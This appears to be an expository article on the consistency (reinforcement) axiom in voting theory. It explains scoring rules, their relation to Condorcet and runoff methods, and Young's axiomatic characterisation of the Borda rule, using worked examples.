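# The consistency axiom in voting theory and the characterisation of scoring rules

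## Voting rules for electorates of any size

A voting rule satisfies the consistency axiom, also called reinforcement, if whenever two disjoint groups of voters, voting separately on the same alternatives, reach the same verdict, the combined group reaches that verdict too. Few methods meet this condition. A rule that picks winners from ranked ballots and treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike can be consistent only if it awards points by rank and adds them up, perhaps with further rounds of points to break ties.

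The axiom belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Smith and H. P. Young introduced it independently. In 1973 Smith stated it for collective rankings, under the name separability: if each of two bodies of voters prefers candidate A to candidate B, the combined body should prefer A to B. In 1974 Young stated it for sets of winners, under the name consistency, and used it to characterise a points method that Jean-Charles de Borda had proposed in the eighteenth century. Characterising a rule means giving a set of conditions that only that rule meets in full. Young also published a theorem on rankings in 1974 that is close to Smith's. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, judges Young's proof shorter and clearer.

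"Consistency" here does not mean freedom from contradiction. It is also a different property from "Condorcet consistency", with which it often conflicts. A "scoring rule" here is a way of counting ballots, not a way of grading probability forecasts.

### Profiles and their addition

Take a finite set of m alternatives, which may be candidates, bills or places to hold a conference. Each voter submits a ballot that ranks all of them from best to worst without ties. A profile is a list of such ballots, one for every voter in some finite group. (Not every author asks this much of voters. In 1981 Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, allowed individual preferences that run in a circle.)

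Two profiles on disjoint groups are added by combining their lists of ballots, leaving each ballot unchanged. For example, suppose two wards of a town, East with five voters and West with six, are choosing among a, b and c. The ballot "abc" ranks a first, b second and c third.

| Ballot | East | West | Both wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| acb | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| bca | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| cba | 0 | 2 | 2 |

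Three alternatives allow six rankings, and no voter in the town holds bac or cab. If only the number of voters behind each ranking matters, a vector of six whole numbers describes a profile completely. In the order abc, acb, bac, bca, cab, cba, East is (2,3,0,0,0,0), West is (0,0,0,4,0,2), and the town is their sum, (2,3,0,4,0,2). With m alternatives, the vector has m! entries. Multiplying it by k gives a larger electorate with k copies of each original voter. Merlin points out that this representation turns questions about lists of ballots into questions in linear algebra and geometry, and the later proofs rely on that.

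The step from lists to vectors needs anonymity, the requirement that a rule treat all voters equally. A rule that gives a committee's chair a casting vote violates it, because the result can change when the chair and an ordinary member swap ballots. When the electorate can vary, anonymity also links different populations, as Merlin notes. If five voters in another town cast the same ballots as the voters in East, the rule must give both towns the same result.

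Most earlier work fixed the set of voters, so profiles from different electorates could not be added. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded the modern subject, fixed both the alternatives and the people, and asked for a rule covering whatever preferences those people might have. May did the same in the 1952 characterisation of majority rule for two alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), methods for recurring elections, with new candidates and new voters each time, therefore cannot be studied directly in Arrow's framework. The impossibility theorem is still relevant to them, since a method that cannot work well once is unlikely to work well repeatedly.

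Arrow's framework contains conditions that compare one profile with another. The best known is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the social comparison of x and y may depend only on how individuals compare x and y. These conditions compare profiles of the same people with different preferences, whereas consistency compares profiles of different groups of people. Applying consistency to the two wards requires a result for five voters, for six and for all eleven, but a rule for exactly eleven voters gives only the last. A rule that covers electorates up to some maximum size is also insufficient, since two groups below the maximum may exceed it together. The rule therefore has to cover every finite electorate, and Smith describes this requirement as the paper's chief departure from earlier work.

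A voting rule for electorates of any size is a family of rules, one for each possible group of voters, and the definition does not require these rules to be related. For example, a rule could count only first places when the number of voters is odd and use Borda's points when it is even, and it would still be well defined and anonymous. The consistency axiom relates the results for different groups.

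### Three kinds of verdict

A choice rule assigns to each profile a nonempty set of winners, the choice set. Ideally this set has one member, but ties are sometimes unavoidable. Neutrality, the counterpart of anonymity for alternatives, requires that if every voter swaps the names of two alternatives, the result swaps them too. A rule that keeps the existing law unless two thirds of the voters want a new one is not neutral. If three voters cast the ballots abc, bca and cab, then renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. An anonymous rule must choose the same winners as before, while a neutral rule must rename them. A rule that is both must therefore choose {a, b, c}, the only nonempty set that the renaming leaves unchanged.

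A ranking rule assigns each profile a single social ranking, which may contain ties. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), calls such a ranking a weak ordering and defines it by two properties. First, for any alternatives x and y, x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x. Second, if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

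Another kind of rule returns a set of strict rankings, all equally good. The main example is Kemeny's rule, which selects the rankings that disagree least with the ballots. On the three ballots above, an anonymous and neutral ranking rule must return a three-way tie. Kemeny's rule selects abc, bca and cab and rejects the other three orders, so its output contains information that the tie does not.

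The kind of result a voting rule produces determines what it means for two groups to agree. If one group arrives at the order bac and another at bca, they agree on the winner, b, but not on the full ranking.

- If the verdict is a choice set, the groups agree completely, since both elect b.
- If it is one social ranking, and one reads it pair by pair as Smith does, they agree that b is above a and above c, and disagree about a and c.
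- If it is a set of strict rankings, they have nothing in common, because neither order belongs to the other group's set. Consistency then places no constraint on the combined group.

The same sentence about "a shared verdict" is thus a different axiom in each setting, and it is much weaker when the verdicts are whole rankings. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 2006) surveys more than forty characterisations, sorts them by type of output, and defines reinforcement separately for choice sets, rankings and sets of orders. Several results that seem to contradict each other concern different types of output.

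### Scoring rules

Fix m numbers s1, s2, ..., sm. A scoring rule gives an alternative s1 points for every ballot that places it first, s2 points for every ballot that places it second, and so on. If x stands in rank k on n_k(x) ballots, its total is

s1·n_1(x) + s2·n_2(x) + ... + sm·n_m(x).

As a choice rule, the method elects whichever alternative has the highest total, and as a ranking rule, it orders all alternatives by their totals.

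For three alternatives, plurality has the vector (1,0,0) and counts only first places, as in elections where each voter marks one name. Antiplurality has the vector (1,1,0), so each voter in effect votes against the alternative they rank last. The Borda rule has the vector (2,1,0), or (m−1, m−2, ..., 1, 0) for m alternatives, with equal gaps between successive ranks. Scoring vectors in sport can have unequal gaps. In Formula One, where each race corresponds to a voter, a win has been worth 25 points since 2010, second place 18 and third place 15.

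On the ballots of the eleven voters in the two wards, these three rules elect three different winners.

| Alternative | First places | Second places | Last places | Plurality | Antiplurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 6 | **5** | 5 | 10 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | **12** |
| c | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | **9** | 11 |

Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter, because multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the order of the alternatives unchanged. For example, (2,1,0) and (1,0,−1) are the same rule. If first place is worth more than last, one can therefore set s1 = 1 and s3 = 0 and describe the rule by t, the score for second place. The totals in the town are then 5 for a, 4 + 4t for b and 2 + 7t for c. Alternative a wins when t is below 1/4, b wins when t is between 1/4 and 2/3, and c wins when t is above 2/3.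 Plurality has t = 0, Borda t = 1/2 and antiplurality t = 1. The ballots provide no basis for choosing t, which is one reason to look for axioms that single out a value.

Young's definition does not require the scores to fall with rank. The vectors (0,0,1) and (0,0,0) also define scoring rules. In the town, the first elects a, the alternative that six of the eleven voters place last, and the second declares everything tied. Consistency does not determine the direction of the scores, because adding up points for last places is just as consistent as adding up points for first places. Smith handles direction with a separate condition, monotonicity, which says that moving an alternative up on a ballot should not harm it. Smith shows that a point system satisfies this condition exactly when no place earns fewer points than a lower place. Without a further axiom of this kind, a theorem that a rule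 is a scoring rule leaves open whether ranking an alternative higher helps or hurts it.

### Margins and the Condorcet winner

Another way to read a profile is to compare the alternatives two at a time. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In the town, six voters prefer b to a and five prefer a to b, so b has a margin of 1 over a. When profiles are combined, their margins add. The margin of a over b is 5 in East and −6 in West, so it is −1 in the town.

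A Condorcet winner is an alternative with a positive margin over every other. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary and critic of Borda. In the town, b is a Condorcet winner because it also beats c, by six votes to five. The plurality winner, a, loses to both b and c.

There may be no Condorcet winner. In Arrow's introductory example from 1950, the three ballots are abc, bca and cab. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they do not yield a ranking.

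Borda's points and majority margins look like rival sources of information, yet margins are enough to work out the Borda result. With the scores m−1, ..., 1, 0, a ballot gives x exactly one point for each alternative below it. The Borda total of x is therefore the number of voters who prefer x to y, added up over all other alternatives y. If there are n voters, the number who prefer x to y is half of n plus the margin of x over y. Summing over the m−1 rivals gives

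Borda total of x = (m−1)·n/2 + half the sum of x's margins.

The first term is the same for every alternative, so the order depends only on the margins. In the town, that term is 11. Alternative b has margins of 1 and 1, for a total of 12; c has margins of 1 and −1, for a total of 11; and a has margins of −1 and −1, for a total of 10. These totals match the table.

Plurality has no such formula, because the margins don't determine its winner. Suppose four newcomers join the town, two with the ballot bac and two with its reverse, cab. Their ballots leave every margin unchanged, and each alternative gains 4 Borda points, so the Borda order is still b, c, a. But b now has six first places to five for a, so the plurality winner changes from a to b.

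## What consistency requires when a society is split in two

Let f be a choice rule, and let P and Q be profiles on two disjoint groups of voters, so that P + Q is the profile of everyone together. Young's axiom connects the three choice sets:

if f(P) and f(Q) have a member in common, then f(P + Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q).

The right-hand side is the intersection, the set of alternatives in both choice sets. If one ward elects a alone and another elects a and b in a tie, the two wards together must elect a alone. The axiom also implies that a town that does not elect a cannot be split into two wards that both elect a.

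When there are more than two wards, they can be added one at a time. If some alternative wins in every ward, the town elects exactly the alternatives that every ward elects. It is not enough for each pair of wards to share a winner. Under antiplurality, a one-voter ward elects a and b if the voter ranks c last, b and c if the voter ranks a last, and a and c if the voter ranks b last. Any two of these wards share exactly one winner, but all three share none, and together they produce a three-way tie.

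### Shared winners stay, and nobody joins them

The equation contains two requirements:

- Every alternative that both groups elect is a winner in the union.
- If there is such an alternative, the union has no other winners.

Jimeno, García and Pérez (2011), in *Extensions of the Young and Levenglick result*, state both requirements together by saying that the union chooses "those and only those" candidates that both groups choose. The two requirements are equivalent for a rule that always elects exactly one candidate, but they differ when a rule allows ties.

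The Pareto rule elects every undominated alternative, where one alternative dominates another if every voter prefers it. This rule meets the first requirement. If x is undominated in one group, then for each rival some voter in that group prefers x to the rival, and that voter is also in the union. But the rule fails the second requirement. A single voter with the ballot abc elects a, and two other voters with the ballots abc and bac elect a and b. The only shared winner is a, yet the three voters together elect both a and b, because one of them prefers b to a.

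Whether this counts against the rule depends on how one reads a choice set. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, explains the axiom by treating the chosen outcomes as equally good and better than all the others. On that reading, the pair of voters is indifferent between a and b while the third voter favours a, so a should win outright. One could instead read the choice set as a shortlist of alternatives that nobody has ruled out. A larger, more varied group might well have a longer shortlist, which would make the second requirement much less appealing.

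A rule can also meet the second requirement and fail the first. Suppose a town uses the Borda rule and lets ties stand when at most 100 people vote, but breaks them alphabetically when more people vote. If two groups of 60 each elect a and b in a tie, all 120 voters together elect only a, which drops the shared winner b without adding a new winner.

The full equation implies that if f(P) contains every alternative, then f(P + Q) = f(Q), because the intersection of f(P) and f(Q) is f(Q). A group whose votes produce a tie among all alternatives therefore doesn't change the result of any group it joins. For example, an anonymous and neutral rule must tie all three alternatives on the ballots abc, bca and cab. If the rule is also consistent, adding those three ballots to a profile never changes the result.

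### When the groups share no winner

If the two choice sets have no member in common, the equation does not directly constrain the choice for the union. In the town of eleven voters, plurality and the Borda rule both elect a in East and b in West. Both rules are consistent, yet for the whole town plurality elects a and Borda elects b. The axiom does not require the larger group's winner to win overall, since plurality elects the winner of East, the smaller ward.

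The union may also elect an alternative that neither group elects. Suppose five voters in one ward put a first and four put c first, while in another five put b first and four put c first. Plurality elects a in the first ward, b in the second and c in the two together, where c has eight votes and a and b have five each. Such a result violates consistency only if the wards have a winner in common.

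Even when two groups have no winner in common, consistency can sometimes determine the result, because the same voters can be divided differently. Take two voters with the ballot abc and one with bac, and suppose that a single voter always gets their favourite. Dividing the voters by ballot gives one group that elects a and one that elects b, so the axiom does not apply. Now divide them into a pair with the ballots abc and bac, and a single voter with abc. Swapping the names a and b just exchanges the pair's ballots, so an anonymous and neutral rule must elect both a and b or neither. If the rule never elects c when everyone prefers a to c, it elects both. The single voter elects a alone, so consistency makes a the only winner among the three voters. The proofs of the main theorems rely heavily on choosing a convenient division in this way.

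### The axiom for rankings and for sets of rankings

For ranking rules, the axiom compares two alternatives at a time. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, state it in two clauses. First, if both groups rank x at least as high as y, the union does too. Second, if at least one group also ranks x strictly above y, so does the union. Neither clause applies when one group prefers x and the other prefers y.

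*Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) adapts the condition to committees using only "at least as good", as in the first clause. For ordinary rankings, that clause is weak on its own. A rule that follows the voter's ranking when one person votes and ties everything when two or more do would satisfy it. The strict clause rules this out because it requires the union to keep a preference that one group holds and the other does not oppose.

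With both clauses, the pairwise form implies Young's form for the alternatives at the top of the ranking. Suppose a is at the top in both groups. Then each group ranks a at least as high as every other alternative, and so does the union. If d is not at the top in one group, that group ranks a strictly above d, while the other ranks a at least as high as d. The union therefore ranks a strictly above d, and d is not a winner.

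The same argument works at the bottom of the ranking. If z is last in both groups and d is not last in one of them, Goto and Nakada's strict clause requires the union to rank d above z. The clause therefore implies an upper bound on the union's last-placed alternatives whenever the two groups share a last-placed alternative, although Goto and Nakada write that such a bound has no counterpart in the pairwise axiom because it settles cases of disagreement.

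The converse is false. One counterexample is a ranking rule that places the Borda winners at the top and ties all other alternatives below them. Its winners satisfy Young's form. Two voters with the ballot abc produce the ranking "a, then b and c tied", and a third voter with the ballot bac produces "b, then a and c tied". Since the first group ties b with c and the second ranks b higher, the pairwise form requires the union to rank b above c. But a wins the union with 5 Borda points to b's 4, so the rule again ties b with c. It therefore violates the pairwise form, which constrains how the losers are ranked as well as who wins.

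A rule may instead return a set of strict rankings. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, imagine two committees that meet separately and reach the same consensus ranking, which should remain their consensus when they meet together. The formula is the same as for choice sets, except that f(P) and f(Q) now contain rankings. If these two sets overlap, the rule applied to the combined electorate must return exactly the rankings common to both.

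To compare this form with the pairwise one, Lederer replaces a social ranking that has ties with the set of all strict rankings that break those ties. The pairwise form then implies the form for sets. Suppose that a strict ranking r breaks the ties in both groups' social rankings. Whenever r places x above y, both groups rank x at least as high as y, so the union does too, and r also breaks the ties in the union's ranking. Now suppose that another strict ranking s places x above y although one of the groups ranks y strictly above x. Then r must place y above x, so the other group ranks y at least as high as x. By the strict clause, the union ranks y strictly above x, so s is not in the union's set.

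Consistency can be required of choice sets or of sets of rankings. A set of rankings gives a choice set containing every alternative that comes first in at least one of the rankings. Two groups can agree on a winner without sharing a ranking, as with the orders bac and bca, so Young and Levenglick describe the form for rankings as intuitively less demanding. Kemeny's rule satisfies this form, but the winners it selects do not satisfy Young's form for choice sets.

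Strictly speaking, though, neither form of consistency implies the other. Young and Levenglick construct a rule that is consistent in its winners, because they are the Borda winners, but not in its full rankings. A simpler rule of this kind for three alternatives places a Borda winner first, then orders the other two by majority if the number of voters is odd and against the majority if it is even. If two voters both submit the ballot abc, the rule gives the ranking abc for each voter alone but acb for the two together. The winner is a in every case, but the combined ranking differs from the one the voters shared.

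### Why adding points satisfies the axiom

The proof that scoring rules are consistent takes two lines. Write S(P, x) for the points that x receives from profile P.

1. Each ballot gives out its points without regard to the other ballots, so S(P + Q, x) = S(P, x) + S(Q, x).
2. If a has the highest total in both groups, it has the highest total in the union, and any alternative with a lower total than a in either group has a lower total than a in the union.

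The same argument, applied to just two totals, proves the pairwise form. Lederer applies it to rules that give points to whole rankings and return the rankings with the most points, a class that includes Kemeny's rule. In each case, the rule maximises a total, and the total for the whole society is the sum of the groups' totals. The proof works whichever places earn more points.

Composite scoring rules, which compare candidates by one set of total scores and use a second set only to break ties, are also consistent. If a is at least as good as b in both groups, it is at least as good in the union, because adding the totals cannot reverse the comparison. If a is also strictly better in one group, it is strictly better in the union.

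### Instant runoff fails with 26 voters

Instant runoff also starts by counting points, one for each first place, but it recounts after each elimination. It removes the alternative with the fewest first places and passes each of that alternative's ballots to the next remaining alternative ranked on that ballot. It repeats this until one alternative is left.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
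| Ballot abc | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ballot bac | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Ballot cab | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| First places for a, b, c | 4, 6, 3 | 4, 3, 6 | 8, 9, 9 |
| First elimination | c | b | a |
| Last round | a 7, b 6 | a 7, c 6 | b 17, c 9 |
| Instant-runoff winner | **a** | **a** | **b** |
| Borda totals for a, b, c | 17, 16, 6 | 17, 10, 12 | 34, 26, 18 |
| Borda winner | **a** | **a** | **a** |

Both groups elect a, but the union elects b, even though 17 of the 26 voters prefer a to b. In each group, a has only four first places but avoids elimination because one rival, c in the first group and b in the second, has three. Each rival has six first places in the other group, so b and c have nine each in the union, and a comes last with eight. An alternative that comes last in both groups also comes last in the union, but a can avoid last place in both and still come last when they combine.

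The same example does not violate the form of consistency for rankings. Reading the eliminations backwards gives the ranking abc in the first group and acb in the second. The groups share no ranking, so this form permits any result in the union. Lederer lists runoff versions of scoring rules among the methods that satisfy it. To see why when there are no ties, suppose two groups eliminate the alternatives in the same order. At every stage, the same alternative has the lowest count in both groups, and therefore in the union.

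Ties require a qualification. Suppose that instant runoff returns every ranking that some way of breaking ties can produce. In one group of ten voters, three rank the candidates acb, three bac and four cab. In another group of ten, three rank them acb, three bca and four cab. In both groups a and b tie for the fewest first places. The first group returns cba and acb, and the second returns cba and cab, so they share only cba. The union, where a and b tie again, returns cab as well as cba, so the second half of the axiom fails.

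### The Pareto principle

Young presented consistency as an extension of the Pareto principle, which says that if every voter prefers x to y, society should too. Consistency applies the same idea to groups of voters. If the voting rule gives the same result for each group separately, it should give that result for the groups combined.

Neither consistency nor the Pareto principle implies the other. The rule that elects all Pareto-undominated alternatives satisfies the Pareto principle by construction but is inconsistent. The rule that elects the alternatives with the lowest Borda total is consistent but violates the Pareto principle, since it elects c when every voter ranks a first, b second and c third.

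Faithfulness requires a society of one person to choose that person's favourite. If all voters have the same favourite, a faithful rule elects it for each voter taken alone, and consistency ensures that the rule still elects it as voters are added one at a time to form the whole electorate. Young and Levenglick use the corresponding argument for rankings to show that faithfulness and consistency together guarantee that society adopts a ranking that all its members share.

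For choice rules, however, faithfulness and consistency do not imply the full Pareto principle. Suppose a scoring rule for four alternatives gives 10, 0, 9 and 0 points for first, second, third and fourth place. The rule is faithful because a voter's favourite gets the most points from that voter's ballot. With the two ballots abcd and dbca, the totals are 10 for a, 0 for b, 18 for c and 10 for d. The rule elects c, although both voters prefer b to c. Skowron and colleagues note that excluding such scores would require adding a Pareto-type axiom to Young's characterisation.

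The pairwise form of consistency avoids the problem if faithfulness means reproducing a single voter's entire ranking. If every voter ranks x above y, then so does every one-person society, and x stays above y as the voters are added one at a time.

### Homogeneity

A rule is homogeneous if replacing every voter by the same number of identical voters leaves the result unchanged. An anonymous rule gives a group and its copy the same choice set, so if the rule is consistent,

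f(2P) = f(P) ∩ f(P) = f(P).

Adding further copies one at a time extends this to any multiple. Anonymity is necessary here because the copies are different people.

Homogeneity alone is enough to exclude the odd-and-even rule from the previous section, which uses plurality for odd electorates and Borda for even ones. The rule elects a in the town of eleven voters, but it elects b if every voter is duplicated.

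But homogeneity is much weaker than consistency, because it only covers combining a group with copies of itself. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, define homogeneity as requiring only that doubling the electorate leaves the result unchanged. Instant runoff satisfies this condition because doubling the electorate doubles every count in every round, so the eliminations do not change. The 26-voter example combines two groups with different ballots, so homogeneity does not apply to it.

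### Participation

A voting rule satisfies participation if voting never hurts a voter. For rules with a single winner, *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) defines this to mean that each voter likes the winner if they vote at least as much as the winner if they abstain. A violation is called a no-show paradox.

Participation resembles consistency with one of the groups reduced to a single person. The common remark that consistency is the stronger condition needs a further premise, as the rule that elects the alternative with the lowest Borda total shows. Suppose one person has voted bca. The totals are 0 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c, so a wins. A second person then votes abc, and the totals become 2 for a, 3 for b and 1 for c, so c wins. By voting, the newcomer has replaced their favourite with the alternative they like least. Consistency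 does not prevent this, because the rule elects c when the newcomer is the only voter, despite their preference for a.

Adding faithfulness to consistency protects a newcomer's first choice but, under a choice rule, not their lower preferences. If the existing voters elect a and a newcomer's favourite is a, a faithful and consistent rule elects a alone. But with scores of 10, 0, 9 and 0 for first to fourth place, one voter with the ballot bacd elects b. If a newcomer then votes abcd, c wins with 18 points, against 10 each for a and b. The newcomer prefers b to c, so would have done better by not voting.

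A scoring rule satisfies participation if a lower place never earns more points than a higher one and a fixed order of alternatives breaks any ties. A newcomer who prefers b to c then gives b at least as many points as c, so that ballot cannot make c overtake b. For ranking rules in the pairwise form, it is enough that the rule reproduces a single voter's ranking. If b was at the top before the newcomer arrived and the newcomer ranks b above c, the ranking for the union must also place b above c. Many authors, including Lederer, build the premise about scores into their definition of a scoring rule, which may explain why the common remark is often made without qualification.

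Participation does not imply consistency either. Suppose that a proposal passes if at least 100 people support it, however many oppose it. Supporting the proposal can only help it, and opposing it has no effect, so nobody loses by taking part. But two towns with 60 supporters each would reject the proposal separately and adopt it together. This rule favours the status quo, but maximin, which elects the alternative whose worst margin is highest, is a neutral example. Brandt and colleagues report that with three candidates and a fixed order for breaking ties, maximin avoids the no-show paradox. But it is inconsistent, like every rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

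## Young's characterisation of the Borda rule

Every scoring rule is consistent, so consistency alone does not distinguish the Borda rule from plurality or antiplurality. In *An axiomatization of Borda's rule*, Young (1974) showed that, for any fixed number of alternatives, the Borda rule is the only choice rule that is neutral, consistent and faithful and has the cancellation property.

The theorem covers all choice rules, including those, like instant runoff and maximin, that do not simply add up points. That the winner must have the most points is therefore a conclusion and not an assumption. (Young's second proof, from 1975, takes the other route and first shows that consistency forces a rule to count points. Nitzan and Rubinstein's version of 1981 concerns complete rankings.)

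### Faithfulness and cancellation

Faithfulness requires that, in a society of one person, the rule choose that person's favourite and nothing else. This excludes the rule that elects the candidate with the lowest Borda total and the rule that always declares everything tied. The condition is weak because it applies only to one-person societies and concerns only that person's first choice.

Cancellation requires all alternatives to tie whenever every margin is zero. The simplest case is two voters with opposite ballots, abc and cba. Plurality elects a and c, and antiplurality elects b, so both violate the condition. If first place is worth 1 point, second place t and third place 0, then a and c have 1 point each and b has 2t. Only t = 1/2, the Borda rule, produces a tie. In the town of eleven voters, the ballots gave no reason to prefer one t to another, but cancellation requires t = 1/2,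 so b wins.

Cancellation requires a tie when all pairwise margins are zero, but Borda totals can be equal even when the margins are not zero. For example, the ballots abc, bca and cab give each alternative 3 Borda points, although a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Most of the proof shows that the axioms together force a tie in such cases too.

With two alternatives, the Borda rule is majority rule and the theorem is easy to prove. In *ボルダルールの公理化定理に関して*, a reconstruction of Young's argument, Nagahisa (長久, 2022) points out that Young tacitly assumes at least three alternatives, and proves the two-alternative case by induction on the number of voters. If the alternatives a and b have equal support, they tie by cancellation. If a has more support, Nagahisa sets aside one of its supporters. Among the remaining voters, a is still tied or ahead, so it is one of their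 winners. The voter set aside elects a alone, so by consistency the whole group does too. This argument does not use neutrality.

### Only the margins matter

For three or more alternatives, the first step is to show that two profiles with the same margins have the same winners. Let P and Q be such profiles on disjoint groups, and let −Q consist of new voters who submit the ballots of Q in reverse. Reversing a ballot changes the sign of its contribution to every margin. Both P + (−Q) and Q + (−Q) therefore have zero margins, and cancellation makes all alternatives tie in each. Under a consistent rule, a group that ties everything does not change the result of a group it joins, so

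f(P) = f(P + Q + (−Q)) = f(Q).

The first equality comes from adding the balanced group Q + (−Q) to P, and the second from adding the balanced group P + (−Q) to Q. P and Q need not have the same number of voters. If they share some voters, one can compare each with a copy of Q on new voters.

Young does not have to assume anonymity, the condition that the rule treats voters equally, because it follows from the rule's dependence on margins. If two voters exchange ballots, every margin stays the same, and so does the result.

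### Margins that are fractions

The rest of the proof divides and subtracts margins, which can produce numbers that are not the margins of any profile. Each strict ballot adds 1 to a margin or subtracts 1 from it, so the margins of a profile are all odd if the number of voters is odd and all even if it is even. Brandl and Peters (2019), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, cite a result by Debord that this is the only restriction on whole-number margins. Even margins can be built from pairs of ballots such as abc and cab, in which a beats b by 2 and the other two margins are zero. With more alternatives, one voter ranks a and b first and the other ranks them last, both with a above b, and the two rank the rest in opposite orders.

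Let D be a list of rational margins. Some whole multiple of D is the list of margins of an actual profile P, so we can define f(D) as f(P). The choice of multiple does not matter. If P has margins nD and P′ has margins n′D, then n′ copies of P and n copies of P′ have the same margins and so the same winners. Copying a profile does not change its winners, so f(P) = f(P′). Nagahisa checks that the extended rule is still consistent, meaning that if f(D) and f(D′) share a member, then f(D + D′) is their intersection.

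### The cyclic part and the Borda part

Of five voters, three cast the ballot abc and two cast bca. The Borda totals are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c. The margins are 1 for a over b, 5 for b over c, and −1 for c over a.

Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, treats such margins as currents of net preference in an electrical circuit whose nodes are the alternatives. The sum of the margins around the circle, here 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, is the "spin" of the profile. Dividing the spin evenly among the three pairs gives the cyclic part, and subtracting the cyclic part from the margins gives the other part.

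| | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Cyclic part | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Borda part | −2/3 | 10/3 | −8/3 |

The margins of each alternative over its rivals sum to 2 for a, 4 for b and −6 for c, and these sums rank the alternatives in the Borda order. Each entry in the last row is a third of the difference between two of the sums, so the entry for a over b is (2 − 4)/3 = −2/3. With m alternatives, the divisor is m instead of 3. Subtracting these entries from the original margins leaves margins that add up to zero for every alternative. Zwicker writes that every profile's margins split into two such parts in exactly one way.

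Even a single ballot has a cyclic part. The ballot abc has the margins 1, 1 and −1, so its spin is 1 and its cyclic part is 1/3 on each pair. The ballots bca and cab also have a spin of 1, and the other three ballots have a spin of −1. On a single ballot, the Borda part always outweighs the cyclic part. When many ballots are combined, the cyclic parts may reinforce each other while the Borda parts cancel, and then the majority preferences form a cycle.

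In the example, all five ballots spin the same way. The majority preferences do not form a cycle, but the spin reverses one of them, so that alternative a beats b by one vote even though b is ahead of a in the Borda part.

### Why cycles drop out

The ballots abc, bca and cab together give a pure cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a margin of 1. Renaming the candidates cyclically leaves this set of ballots unchanged, so neutrality, together with the anonymity shown in the first step, again forces a three-way tie. The reversed ballots give the opposite cycle and also produce a tie. By consistency, adding a pure cycle to a set of margins never changes the winners, so the Borda part alone decides the election.

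More alternatives require more care. Suppose that there are four, that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by equal margins, and that d is level with everyone. All Borda totals are equal, but no renaming that preserves these margins moves d into the place of a, so symmetry alone does not produce a four-way tie. The way out is to build the margins from cycles that visit all four alternatives:

- a over b, b over c, c over d, d over a;
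- a over b, b over d, d over c, c over a;
- a over d, d over b, b over c, c over a.

Each of these is symmetric and ties all four alternatives. When they are added, the margins involving d cancel, leaving twice the cycle among a, b and c. By consistency, that cycle is therefore also a four-way tie. Young uses a theorem from graph theory to show that, in general, cycles through all the alternatives can be combined in suitable proportions to produce any set of margins in which each alternative's margins sum to zero.

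### What the Borda part elects

Multiplying by 3 clears the fractions in the five-voter example and makes the Borda part −2, 10 and −8. The following voters produce these values.

1. Two voters with the ballots abc and acb each elect a on their own, by faithfulness, so the pair elects a alone. The pair gives a a margin of 2 over b and over c and leaves b level with c. A pair with the ballots bac and bca elects b alone in the same way.
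2. Four pairs of a's supporters and five pairs of b's supporters have exactly the margins −2, 10 and −8. Divide them into four groups with the ballots abc, acb, bac and bca, and one remaining pair of b's supporters.
3. In a group of four, c cannot win. If it did, adding two voters with cab and cba, who elect c alone, would by consistency make c the only winner. But then all six possible ballots would be present once, every margin would be zero, and cancellation requires a complete tie.
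4. Exchanging the names a and b reproduces the same four ballots, so a and b both win or both lose. Since someone must win, each group of four elects a and b.
5. The remaining pair elects b alone. Consistency leaves b as the only winner among all 18 voters.

We now add the cyclic part, which is 5 on each pair after the multiplication, using five copies each of the ballots abc, bca and cab. These 15 voters tie all three alternatives, so the combined society of 33 voters still elects b. Its margins are 3, 15 and −3, the same as for three copies of the original five voters. By the first step, those three copies must also elect b, and so must the original five voters.

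The general proof works the same way. It ranks the alternatives by Borda total and builds the Borda part from layers, each of which elects the top few alternatives in that ranking. The winning sets are nested, so their intersection is the smallest of them, which contains exactly the alternatives with the highest total.

Faithfulness is needed only to show that the ballots abc and acb elect a alone. Without it, because b and c are interchangeable in this pair, neutrality allows three results: a alone, b and c together, or a complete tie. The first leads to the Borda rule, the second to the rule that elects the lowest Borda total, and the third to the rule under which everything always ties. The other three axioms therefore allow only these three rules.

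### Two ways around the graph theory

Two years after Young's proof, Hansson and Sahlquist (1976) published a shorter one in *A proof technique for social choice with variable electorate*. They enlarge a profile by adding copies of it in which the alternatives have exchanged places, and they use no linear algebra.

Amplification shows that every alternative wins in any profile where all Borda totals are equal. The proof takes a winner x and makes one copy of the profile for each permutation of the other m − 1 alternatives, keeping x fixed. By neutrality, x wins in every copy. In the union of the copies, x has the same margin over each rival, and that margin is a multiple of x's original sum of margins, which is zero. The margins among the rivals also cancel, because each rival takes every other rival's place equally often. By cancellation, all alternatives tie in the union. Since the copies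 share the winner x, consistency implies that the winners in the union are exactly the alternatives that win in every copy. Every alternative therefore wins in every copy, including the original profile.

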